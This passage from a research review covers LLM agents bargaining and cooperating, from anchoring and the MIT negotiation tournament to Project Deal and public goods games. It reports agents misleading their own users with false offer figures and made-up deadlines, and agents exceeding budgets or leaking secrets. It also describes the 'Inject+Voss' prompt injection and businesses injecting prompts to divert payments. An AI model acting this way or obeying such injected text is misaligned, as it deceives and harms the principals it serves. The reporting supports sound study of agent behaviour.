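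Each group contained only one kind of player. GPT-4o lost little by being generous because the others in its group were just as generous. It would probably have lost badly against Bayesian agents, though the study did not test this. Both language models date from 2024, and the finding that has held up best is that two traders with the same total can have very different weaknesses. The Bayesian agents' method depends on knowing the exact range of possible values, and the researchers doubt that it would carry over to real negotiations, where people meet again and remember how they were treated.

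### Anchors and leaks

In Rubinstein's model, an opening price that nobody would accept has no effect on the result. Among people, a high opening price usually pulls the final price up, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in LLM agents. The paper introduced AgoraBench, a simulator with nine kinds of market, including a monopoly, sales in instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. In the simplest market, the seller opened at $550 for a camera in some runs and at $520 in others. The lower opening reduced the average final price by $5 to $15, depending on the model. When the buyer opened instead, two of the three models paid even less, and the third paid slightly more than before.

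Other habits looked less human. When people haggle, the buyer's offers generally rise and the seller's fall. GPT-4o-mini, as a buyer, offered $480 for a camera, then dropped to $475 and $450, and finally agreed to $480. Taking back its offers and then returning to the first one showed the seller that the buyer's refusals meant little.

Language models that reason before each move also tended to settle too quickly, because they assumed too early that they understood the seller. Oh and colleagues tried a fixed schedule that raises the buyer's offer step by step from 50% to 100% of its budget, but talks with patient sellers dragged on until they stalled, and impatient sellers walked away. In talks over a single product, the open model gpt-oss-20b reached a deal 89% of the time with ordinary reasoning and 6% of the time with the schedule.

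The buyer's agent did better when the researchers told it their scoring formula. One part of the score is the buyer's share of the surplus, (value − price)/(value − cost), which is 0.5 for a desk sold at 70. To calculate this, the agent has to estimate the seller's cost. Without the formula, Gemini 1.5 Pro's private reasoning was about tactics such as feigning a lack of interest. With it, the model reasoned that the seller had come down a long way, so the cost was probably near $400 and $450 would be a fair result. Scores rose for every model, which is partly to be expected when agents know the scoring formula, but agreement rates mostly rose as well.

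An agent can also reveal its limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in bargaining over the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, which is the Nash bargaining solution. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each bargaining with itself, typically settled at $225,000, so the buyer took the whole surplus. Sellers often revealed their minimum early, although they were instructed not to, and a buyer who knows the minimum has little reason to offer more.

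Shah and colleagues also varied each side's bargaining power. A strong party had a good alternative and plenty of time, while a weak one had a poor alternative and a deadline. Theorists disagree about how much an alternative should matter, as the desk example showed, but time pressure should certainly move the price. With full information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was never below $233,800. Each model's prices appear to have stayed near one end of the range regardless of which side was stronger.

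The paper's conclusion that better models do not negotiate better is too strong for a comparison of four small models, and it conflicts with what Liang and Xu found across a much wider range of models. Leaking one's price limit and ignoring a deadline may well be faults of weak models. Anchoring seems more likely to persist in stronger models, given how much Gemini 3 Pro gained from its extreme opening demands against other leading models.

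### The MIT competition

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the agents' instructions. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a tournament modelled on Axelrod's to see what happens when many people try to win. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for an agent and practised on the sale of a used lamp. Their agents then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the agents bargained over a rental contract, the terms of a job and the price of a chair. A contract covers several issues, so the parties can increase the surplus as well as divide it. For example, a tenant who cares most about the move-in date can accept a higher rent to move in earlier.

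Warm agents, meaning friendly and sympathetic ones, did better on every main measure, though many entrants had assumed that politeness is wasted on a machine and written ruthless instructions. Warm agents reached more deals, and their messages contained more gratitude and more questions, both of which were associated with better results. Dominant agents were good at claiming value when they got a deal, but their talks ran longer, and long talks more often ended without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions said that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away from it so often that it did poorly even at claiming value for itself. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and it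 did well on both counts.

Standard bargaining theory does not account for warmth. In Rubinstein's game, a buyer accepts a price of 28.4 as readily from a rude seller as from a polite one. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often refuse to deal with bullies, so it is not very surprising that LLM agents do the same. The evidence that warmth helps has two weaknesses. Entrants chose their own instructions, so those who wrote warm agents may also have written better ones in other ways. The overall ranking also included the other agent's reported satisfaction, which favours friendly agents, although warmth was also associated with better deals. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

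Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote out its aims, the importance of every issue, the point at which it would walk away and what the other side probably wanted. It kept these notes hidden. Textbooks have recommended such preparation for decades, but few people would do it before that many negotiations.

Another entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction it should obey. It sent the other agent a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked for three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Many agents answered honestly. Whenever one of them later proposed something worse than the final offer it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question borrowed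 from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, and waited for a better offer.

Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for satisfaction, which hurt its overall rank. Each negotiation was a single meeting. Outside a tournament, a company that buys only once from a supplier may face no penalty for leaving it dissatisfied. The check on profits that Liang and Xu recommend would not stop the trick either. If a buyer's agent reveals that the desk is worth 100 to its principal and then pays 99, the deal still shows a profit of 1 and passes.

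## What people lose when agents trade for them

A buyer who has an agent haggle over a used bicycle usually sees only the result, not how the talks went. If the seller has an agent too, it may be that no person followed the conversation. People who use agents can lose money because the other side has a stronger agent, because their own agent ignores its instructions, or because the marketplace rewards something other than good offers. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

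### Project Deal

Most negotiation experiments use imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the answers became the agents' instructions. Each participant had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

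Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants were not told about the different models, or which market was real, until they had filled in a survey. The real market, which used only Opus agents, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants then brought in their belongings and exchanged them, and one received a snowboard identical to the one they already owned.

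Participants were randomly assigned an Opus or Haiku agent, so owners of desirable items were no more likely than others to get the better one. Those with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Some of the advantage may come from finding keener trading partners rather than from better haggling, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

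Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, which explained nearly all of the difference. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. An agent's manner did seem to matter in the MIT competition, but the entrants' instructions gave agents much more guidance than a remark such as "lowball at first" in a short interview.

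The participants were volunteers at an AI company who traded with colleagues, and a bad deal cost them a few dollars. Nobody had much reason to cheat. The results show that a better model can get better prices even in a friendly market, but not how large that advantage would be for a company that wanted to exploit it against a consumer.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation, had nine models haggle over more expensive goods: cars, electronics and real estate with real list prices. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study, it paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid to a copy of itself. On a $30,000 car, 2% is $600. Weak sellers did much worse, taking in 7–14% less. In Project Deal the two roles mattered about equally. The list price probably explains the difference. Both sides could see it in the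 simulation, and it usually limited how much a weak buyer overpaid, whereas used goods like the plush dog in Project Deal have no list price.

### Losses that people do not notice

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. A split this close to even could be chance. But a sample of 28 is probably too small to detect a real preference of this size, so the result doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference.

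People outside an experiment would have even less to go on than the participants, who could compare four sets of results. An ordinary seller who gets $38 for a bike never learns that another agent would have got $65. Reading the agents' conversation may not reveal a bad deal either. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents negotiated over packages of several issues. They agreed 96% of the time, and the transcripts read like competent negotiations, but the average deal wasted 20.5% of the value the two sides could have had together. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, yet 77% of the deals failed to include it. A package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have wasted only 3.7 percentage points more.

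An agent can also spend more than its principal would like without making any visible mistake. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices among New York hotels. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 a night for one extra point of review score on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay $500. Some travellers would gladly pay for the nicer room, but the model makes that choice for them, and a traveller who arrives at a pleasant hotel has no reason to suspect that the agent spent more than they would have liked.

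People with a weak agent could switch to a better one, but they won't look for one if they can't tell that theirs is weak. They need someone to give different agents the same tasks and publish the results, as Kireyev did for hotels. Published comparisons wouldn't help people who can't afford the better agent, and Zhu and colleagues worry that differences between agents will widen the gap between rich and poor consumers.

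Newer models can still bargain poorly for their users, and telling them to try harder helps only a little. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a set of tests published in May 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal as buyers but kept almost none of the surplus. Explicit instructions to get the best possible outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's share by 12 percentage points, the largest gain of any model tested. Liang and Xu's buyers did much better, getting about half of the surplus. One likely reason for the difference is that the seller in the Microsoft tests always opened with a price above the buyer's limit, so any price just below the limit may have looked like a success.

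### Agents that break their limits

Zhu and colleagues told each buyer's agent to reject any price above its budget and each seller's agent to reject any price below the wholesale cost. They varied the budget from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, no price was acceptable under both agents' instructions, so the right move was to walk away.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
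|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The violations occurred mostly when budgets were tight. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time when the buyer had the lowest budget. People with little money would therefore be the most likely to have an agent spend more money than they had.

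Generous budgets caused other losses. Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price, typically after they told the seller their budget when asked and accepted the seller's quote near that figure. Agents with plenty of money also tended to take the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest. Weak buyers with low budgets sometimes kept asking for a discount until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

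These are old models, and the strongest ones in Liang and Xu's study never accepted a loss. But a more recent model has made the same mistake. In a conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 agent was buying something worth $41.40 to it. It rejected a price of $70 as too high and offered $32. When the seller came down to $55, the agent accepted, though it should have recognized that price as a loss. One conversation cannot show how often this happens.

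An automatic check like the one Liang and Xu recommend can stop such a deal. Here a safeguard blocked the trade, and both agents got nothing. The seller's cost was $35, so they could still have agreed on a price between $35 and $41.40. A better safeguard would return the bad deal to the agent with an explanation and let the talks continue.

Agents also break instructions other than price limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open models on tasks such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits, and judged them by duties that the law imposes on human agents, including staying within their authority and keeping the principal's secrets. Across the models, 48% of agreements broke at least one duty. Liu also tested the effect of a leak using a simple program that followed fixed rules. The program kept 70% of the surplus on average, but none when Liu added one sentence revealing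 its limit. The opponent's rules required it to offer exactly the revealed limit and never improve on it, which is harsher than how most LLM agents behave today. On one of the models, Liu tried better instructions and a guard written in code, but neither helped much. The models had little or no opportunity to reason before answering, so leading models would probably do better.

A principal can also withhold their true limit from the agent. Someone willing to pay $500 for a phone could set the agent's budget at $420 and have it ask before going higher. The agent then cannot leak the $500 limit, and the lower budget may also make it bargain harder, as a lower budget did in the study by Zhu's group. The drawbacks are some extra interruptions and perhaps a few lost deals.

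### Marketplaces that reward speed

A consumer with a capable and obedient agent can still do badly if the marketplace is poorly designed. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft paper (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), describes a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors and businesses' agents reply with proposals. A customer gets the full value of a purchase if the business offers everything they asked for, and no value otherwise. Suppose a meal with live music is worth $22 to a customer. They come out $12 ahead if they pay $10 at a restaurant that offers both, but lose $9 if they pay $9 at one without music.

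When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better results. The researchers suggest that longer lists lead agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, so more of the early proposals are bad.

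Early proposals matter because the agents usually took the first one. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Arriving first typically gave a proposal a 10- to 30-fold advantage over arriving third, which the researchers describe as speed beating quality. Even in the least biased case, in which GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. This bias harms customers when a better offer would have arrived a few seconds later, though not when the offers are equally good. It also gives businesses a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

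Some businesses also cheated by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or using prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that newer shopping agents also respond to some sales tactics, and measures each tactic by how much more a seller could charge because of it. The agents strongly favoured whichever option came first, but they did not simply copy human weaknesses.

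A platform could collect proposals until a deadline and then show them all at once in random order. The Microsoft experiments suggest this might work. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the first proposal when proposals arrived one by one, but when they saw three identical businesses in a list of search results, they chose each about equally often. Weak models would still need the random order. Five of the 28 models in Kireyev's hotel tests picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. A platform can also guard against fake awards by verifying credentials before displaying them.

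Sellers may also change their prices in response to agents, even without colluding. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market with hidden fees. Assistants that could cancel an unwanted extra saved their users $13.70 per rental day when sellers did not respond. Once sellers could adjust, they raised their daily rates and the saving fell to $8.70. Huang and Xiao had expected people without assistants to pay $3.60 more per day, but found an increase of only about $0.40, which could be due to chance. LLMs also played the people without assistants, so the savings for real customers could be quite different. Market rules again limited what the assistants could do. They normally got the extra cancelled in time in 97% of rentals, but in only 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone.

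### Asking the principal first

The agents in Project Deal never checked with their principals before closing a deal. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of checking in, using eight models and seven bargaining games. An agent that could consult its user, and needed the user's consent to a deal, earned 13.7% more on average. A conversation before the talks began produced about half of that gain on its own. Users who only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, so an approval button that people press without thinking is unlikely to help much.

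The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games. One told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, although the game had no time limit. An LLM played the user in all of these games, and real people might be harder or easier to mislead. Either way, software that asks users to approve a deal should show the other side's actual offer next to the agent's description of it.

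## How agents behave in social dilemmas

Agents can make each other's principals worse off without negotiating. For example, if assistants each booked a table at every restaurant in town, they would leave fewer tables for each other's users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem that has already occurred online, in which small code-hosting websites went down because programs gathering training data for language models were all downloading from them at once.

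Researchers study social dilemmas with games because in a game they know every payoff and can work out the best choice. The results seem contradictory, since nearly all LLM agents contribute to the common good in some experiments and nearly all defect in others.

### How researchers measure cooperation

The simplest test is self-play, in which copies of one model fill every role. The researcher gives each copy the rules, asks for a choice, calculates the payoffs, and repeats the game many times because a model's choices can vary. The cooperation rate is the share of choices that were cooperative. A high rate doesn't show why the copies cooperate. Copies that cooperate unconditionally and copies that play tit for tat both cooperate in every round, so the rate doesn't distinguish the two strategies.

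In cross-play, researchers put different models in the same game, usually in every combination, and average each model's score. The average depends on the opponents, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments. A model that exploits generous partners will score well in a test that includes many of them.

Scripted partners are programs that follow a fixed rule, such as always defecting. Researchers know the rule, so they can calculate the best reply and compare the model's choices with it. Scripted partners also help researchers distinguish tit for tat from unconditional cooperation, which look the same in self-play. Against a program that always defects, a tit-for-tat player stops cooperating after one round, while an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating.

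Replicator dynamics is a way to calculate how a population changes when agents that earn more become more common. Each type of agent starts with a share of the population. At each step, the researcher calculates each type's average payoff against the current mix, then multiplies the type's share by that payoff divided by the population's average payoff. A type's share therefore grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less.

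If half the agents in the game with the caps always cooperate and half always defect, cooperators average 1, because they earn 2 against each other and 0 against defectors. Defectors average 2, because they earn 3 against cooperators and 1 against each other. The population average is 1.5, so the cooperators' share falls from a half to a third (1/2 × 1/1.5) in the first step. It falls to a sixth after the second step and about a twentieth after the third. As agents switch to the type that earns more, the population's average payoff falls towards 1.

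Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with six models that started with equal shares, and GPT-4o died out. This older model cooperated about half the time in most of their one-shot games, while the more recent models, under the same instruction to maximise their own points, nearly always defected.

### A game with a shared disaster

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game that earlier researchers had designed to study how people deal with climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what everyone contributed. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*.

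A fair share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. If every member contributes this much, the group reaches 120 and each player keeps the remaining 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). The two results are equal at *p* = 1/2. At *p* = 0.9, contributing nothing leaves each player only 4 on average, so the group does much better by contributing. At *p* = 0.1 it leaves 36, so a group that contributes its fair share gives up an average of 16 units per player to avoid a fairly small risk. When *p* is below 1/2, contributing the fair share makes the group poorer on average, even though it may look cooperative.

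When *p* is above one half, the game resembles a stag hunt. If the other five players pay exactly their fair share, a player who pays less makes the group miss the target. The best way to underpay is to pay nothing, but at *p* = 0.9 that leaves the player with 4 units on average, compared with 20 for paying the fair share. If the others pay nothing, a single player's 40 units can't reach the target of 120, so paying nothing is best. Everyone paying their fair share and nobody paying are both Nash equilibria, and a player mainly needs to know whether the others can be trusted to pay.

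### Paying whatever the risk

Huynh and colleagues had five models play in groups of six copies of the same model, at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about a fair share whenever the risk was above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at a risk of 0.1.

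A flat pattern of contributions is not necessarily a mistake, because a very cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Luna, also contributed when the risk was zero. Neither caution nor generosity can explain these contributions, because no disaster was possible and the units helped nobody.

The share of groups that reached the target is a poor measure of how well they did. Gemini and Grok groups always reached it, but across all levels of risk Gemini's players kept 20 units on average and Grok's kept 5, because Grok's players continued to pay after the pool was full. Qwen groups reached the target in 2% of games. Each copy of the model typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at about 108. At *p* = 0.9 this is worse than never paying, since each player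 has a one in ten chance of keeping 22 units instead of 40.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. It called the pool a "climate account", said the group "must" reach the target, and did not specify what a player should want. Huynh and colleagues therefore tried neutral wording, then added an opening that told each player "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40.

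| Model | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little. The selfish goal stopped most of the pointless payments at zero risk, but Claude and Gemini still paid a full share at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high.

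In separate questions under the original prompt, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. Errors in calculation alone therefore don't explain their behavior, and asking a model which choice is best is an unreliable way to predict its actions.

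### Other partners at the table

The same researchers placed one model among five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group cannot reach the target. If they contribute 4 units every round, their total of 200 reaches it without the model's help. In both cases the model does best by contributing nothing, but no model did so consistently. A model that does not know its partners are scripted might reasonably contribute for a few rounds to see what they do. Claude and Gemini almost entirely stopped once further contributions could no longer affect the outcome. Qwen and Grok contributed another 8 to 16 units after that point, though arithmetic errors may explain some of this, because the prompt listed past contributions but not the running total.

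Testing different models together revealed a weakness that did not appear when copies of the same model played together. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. If the five Gemini agents each contribute their fair share of 20 units and Qwen contributes 2 units in only nine rounds, the total is 118, just short of the target of 120. Groups of Claude agents usually contributed slightly more than they had to, enough to cover a 2-unit shortfall.

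Huynh and colleagues then simulated people switching to whichever model earned more. They used imitation instead of replicator dynamics. Each agent compares its average payoff with that of another random agent and may copy that agent. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earn the same and 73% if the other earns one unit more. In a population of six who all play together, this process favoured Qwen. At *p* = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

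The difference comes from whom the agents compare themselves with. A player who pays less than the others at its table ends up with more than they do, even if the underpayment causes the disaster. With only one table, agents can imitate only the players at it, but with several, a Qwen agent that caused the disaster at its own table also competes with Gemini agents whose tables succeeded.

### The shared lake

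Two years earlier, models had trouble cooperating at all. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months. The fish left in the lake at the end of each month double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the lake is full and each copy takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, which double to 50, and the sustainable catch falls to 5 tons each.

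Most of the 15 models nearly emptied the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, keeping it going for the whole year in 53% of runs. Agents overused the resource more when they had no monthly discussion. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell to 33%.

Piatti and colleagues blamed the agents' failures on poor foresight, and found that agents did much better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the exact instruction, which also told the agents how much each could take before the stock began to shrink. Some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate that limit themselves.

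### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Two studies in 2025 found that models that reason at length before answering cooperated less, the opposite of what we would expect if poor foresight were the problem. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game in which four players each decide whether to put their money into a common project. The project doubles the money and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, everyone's money doubles, but a player who puts in $100 gets only $50 of it back, so each does better by keeping it. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single game.

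| Model without reasoning → model with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

The models in the first three pairs may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado made a cleaner comparison with GPT-4o by also having it work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. In one example, the final step GPT-4o listed was to "ensure self-interest", although a player in that game could sensibly have had other aims.

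Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of it, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. A person choosing between the two models would have preferred o1, but a group whose members all chose o1 would have earned much less than a group whose members all chose GPT-4o.

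*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. Agents could join a group and spend tokens on rewarding or punishing its other members. Nobody told the agents to be selfish. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens per round, while o1-mini, which does, contributed 5.4. Yet OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at its high reasoning setting (12.6 tokens) than at its low one (9.3). At the high setting, it earned less per round than if nobody had contributed, probably because the agents spent so much on punishment.

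Later work casts doubt on whether reasoning generally makes models less cooperative. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models in six games and found that reasoning versions were no less cooperative on average. Asking models to think step by step made no difference, but asking them to consider what the other players were thinking made them slightly more cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues found in their tests that recent models defected with or without reasoning. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text from earlier reasoning models, so a model may have learned to defect even if it answers without reasoning first.

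In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models tended to optimise over too few rounds, and a prompt that stressed the long run restored their willingness to return cooperation. The models without reasoning instead went along with partners who exploited them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) adds preliminary evidence that reasoning models are better at telling apart dilemmas that look alike but have different payoffs. This fits the results of the collective-risk game, where the two models known to have run without reasoning, Qwen and Grok, made the most damaging mistakes. Reasoning probably helps an agent find the choice that serves its goal, but this is good for the group only if the rules or the goal make cooperation worthwhile.

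### Hundreds of agents

Calling a model for every move becomes expensive with hundreds of players. Willis and colleagues instead asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They requested either a selfish strategy or one that served the group, and collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game. Once the programs exist, games with hundreds of players cost almost nothing to run, and a person can read a strategy before anyone uses it.

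They then simulated 512 people who each chose a model and an attitude and sometimes copied someone whose agent earned more. The results depended heavily on how many agents played each game. The table shows the group's total payoff, from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

| Game | 4 agents per game | 64 agents per game |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
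| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In small groups, some cooperative agents are placed with other cooperators by chance and do so well that others copy them. This hardly ever happens in a group of 64. In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute also weakens as the group grows. The game doubles contributions and divides them equally among all players, so a player gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

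Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population favoured a more cooperative model. This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Willis's group, because the two studies varied different things. Huynh and colleagues always had six players in a game and varied how many agents there were to learn from, while Willis's group kept the population at 512 and varied how many played together. An agent may have good reason to cooperate if it shares a resource with a few others in a large market where people can see which small groups do well, but it mostly has no such reason if it shares the resource with thousands of strangers.

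The simulation leaves out things that could help cooperation. Its agents can't communicate, and they see only how many players cooperated in the last round, not which ones. The simulated people care only about payoffs and can change models freely. The results show where imitation alone would lead, but not how quickly a real market would get there.

### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of game explains part of the disagreement. In a public goods game played once, a player always earns more by keeping its money, so a selfish agent that reasons correctly will defect. In the collective-risk game, when the risk is high, a selfish agent should contribute if it trusts the others to do so. That game also has a definite target, so agents can easily work out an equal share and stick to it.

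The goal stated in the prompt also matters. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while Huynh's original prompt left the goal open. Without a stated goal, many models seem to cooperate by default. But o1-mini mostly kept its tokens in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which also left the goal open.

The story around a game can change behaviour as much as the payoffs do. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, first in neutral terms and then as business decisions such as whether to violate users' privacy. The partner was a program that always cooperated or always defected. All nine models cooperated more in the business versions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 8% for Qwen-3-235B to 76% for GPT-4o-mini.

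Smaller details also affect how agents behave. According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), GPT-4o became more selfish when the researchers shrank all the payoffs in proportion, while Mistral Large became more selfish when they enlarged them. Models that did comparatively well in English often did badly in Vietnamese. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both cases. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that even the format of an agent's character description in the prompt can affect how often it cooperates.

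These factors do not explain everything. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated at very different rates in these four studies:

| Study | Setting | GPT-4o's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Single prisoner's dilemma | 95% |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Repeated public goods game with rewards and punishments | 69% of tokens |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Single games, told to maximise its own points | about 50% in most games |
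| Backmann and colleagues | Repeated games with scripted partners, neutral wording | 20% |

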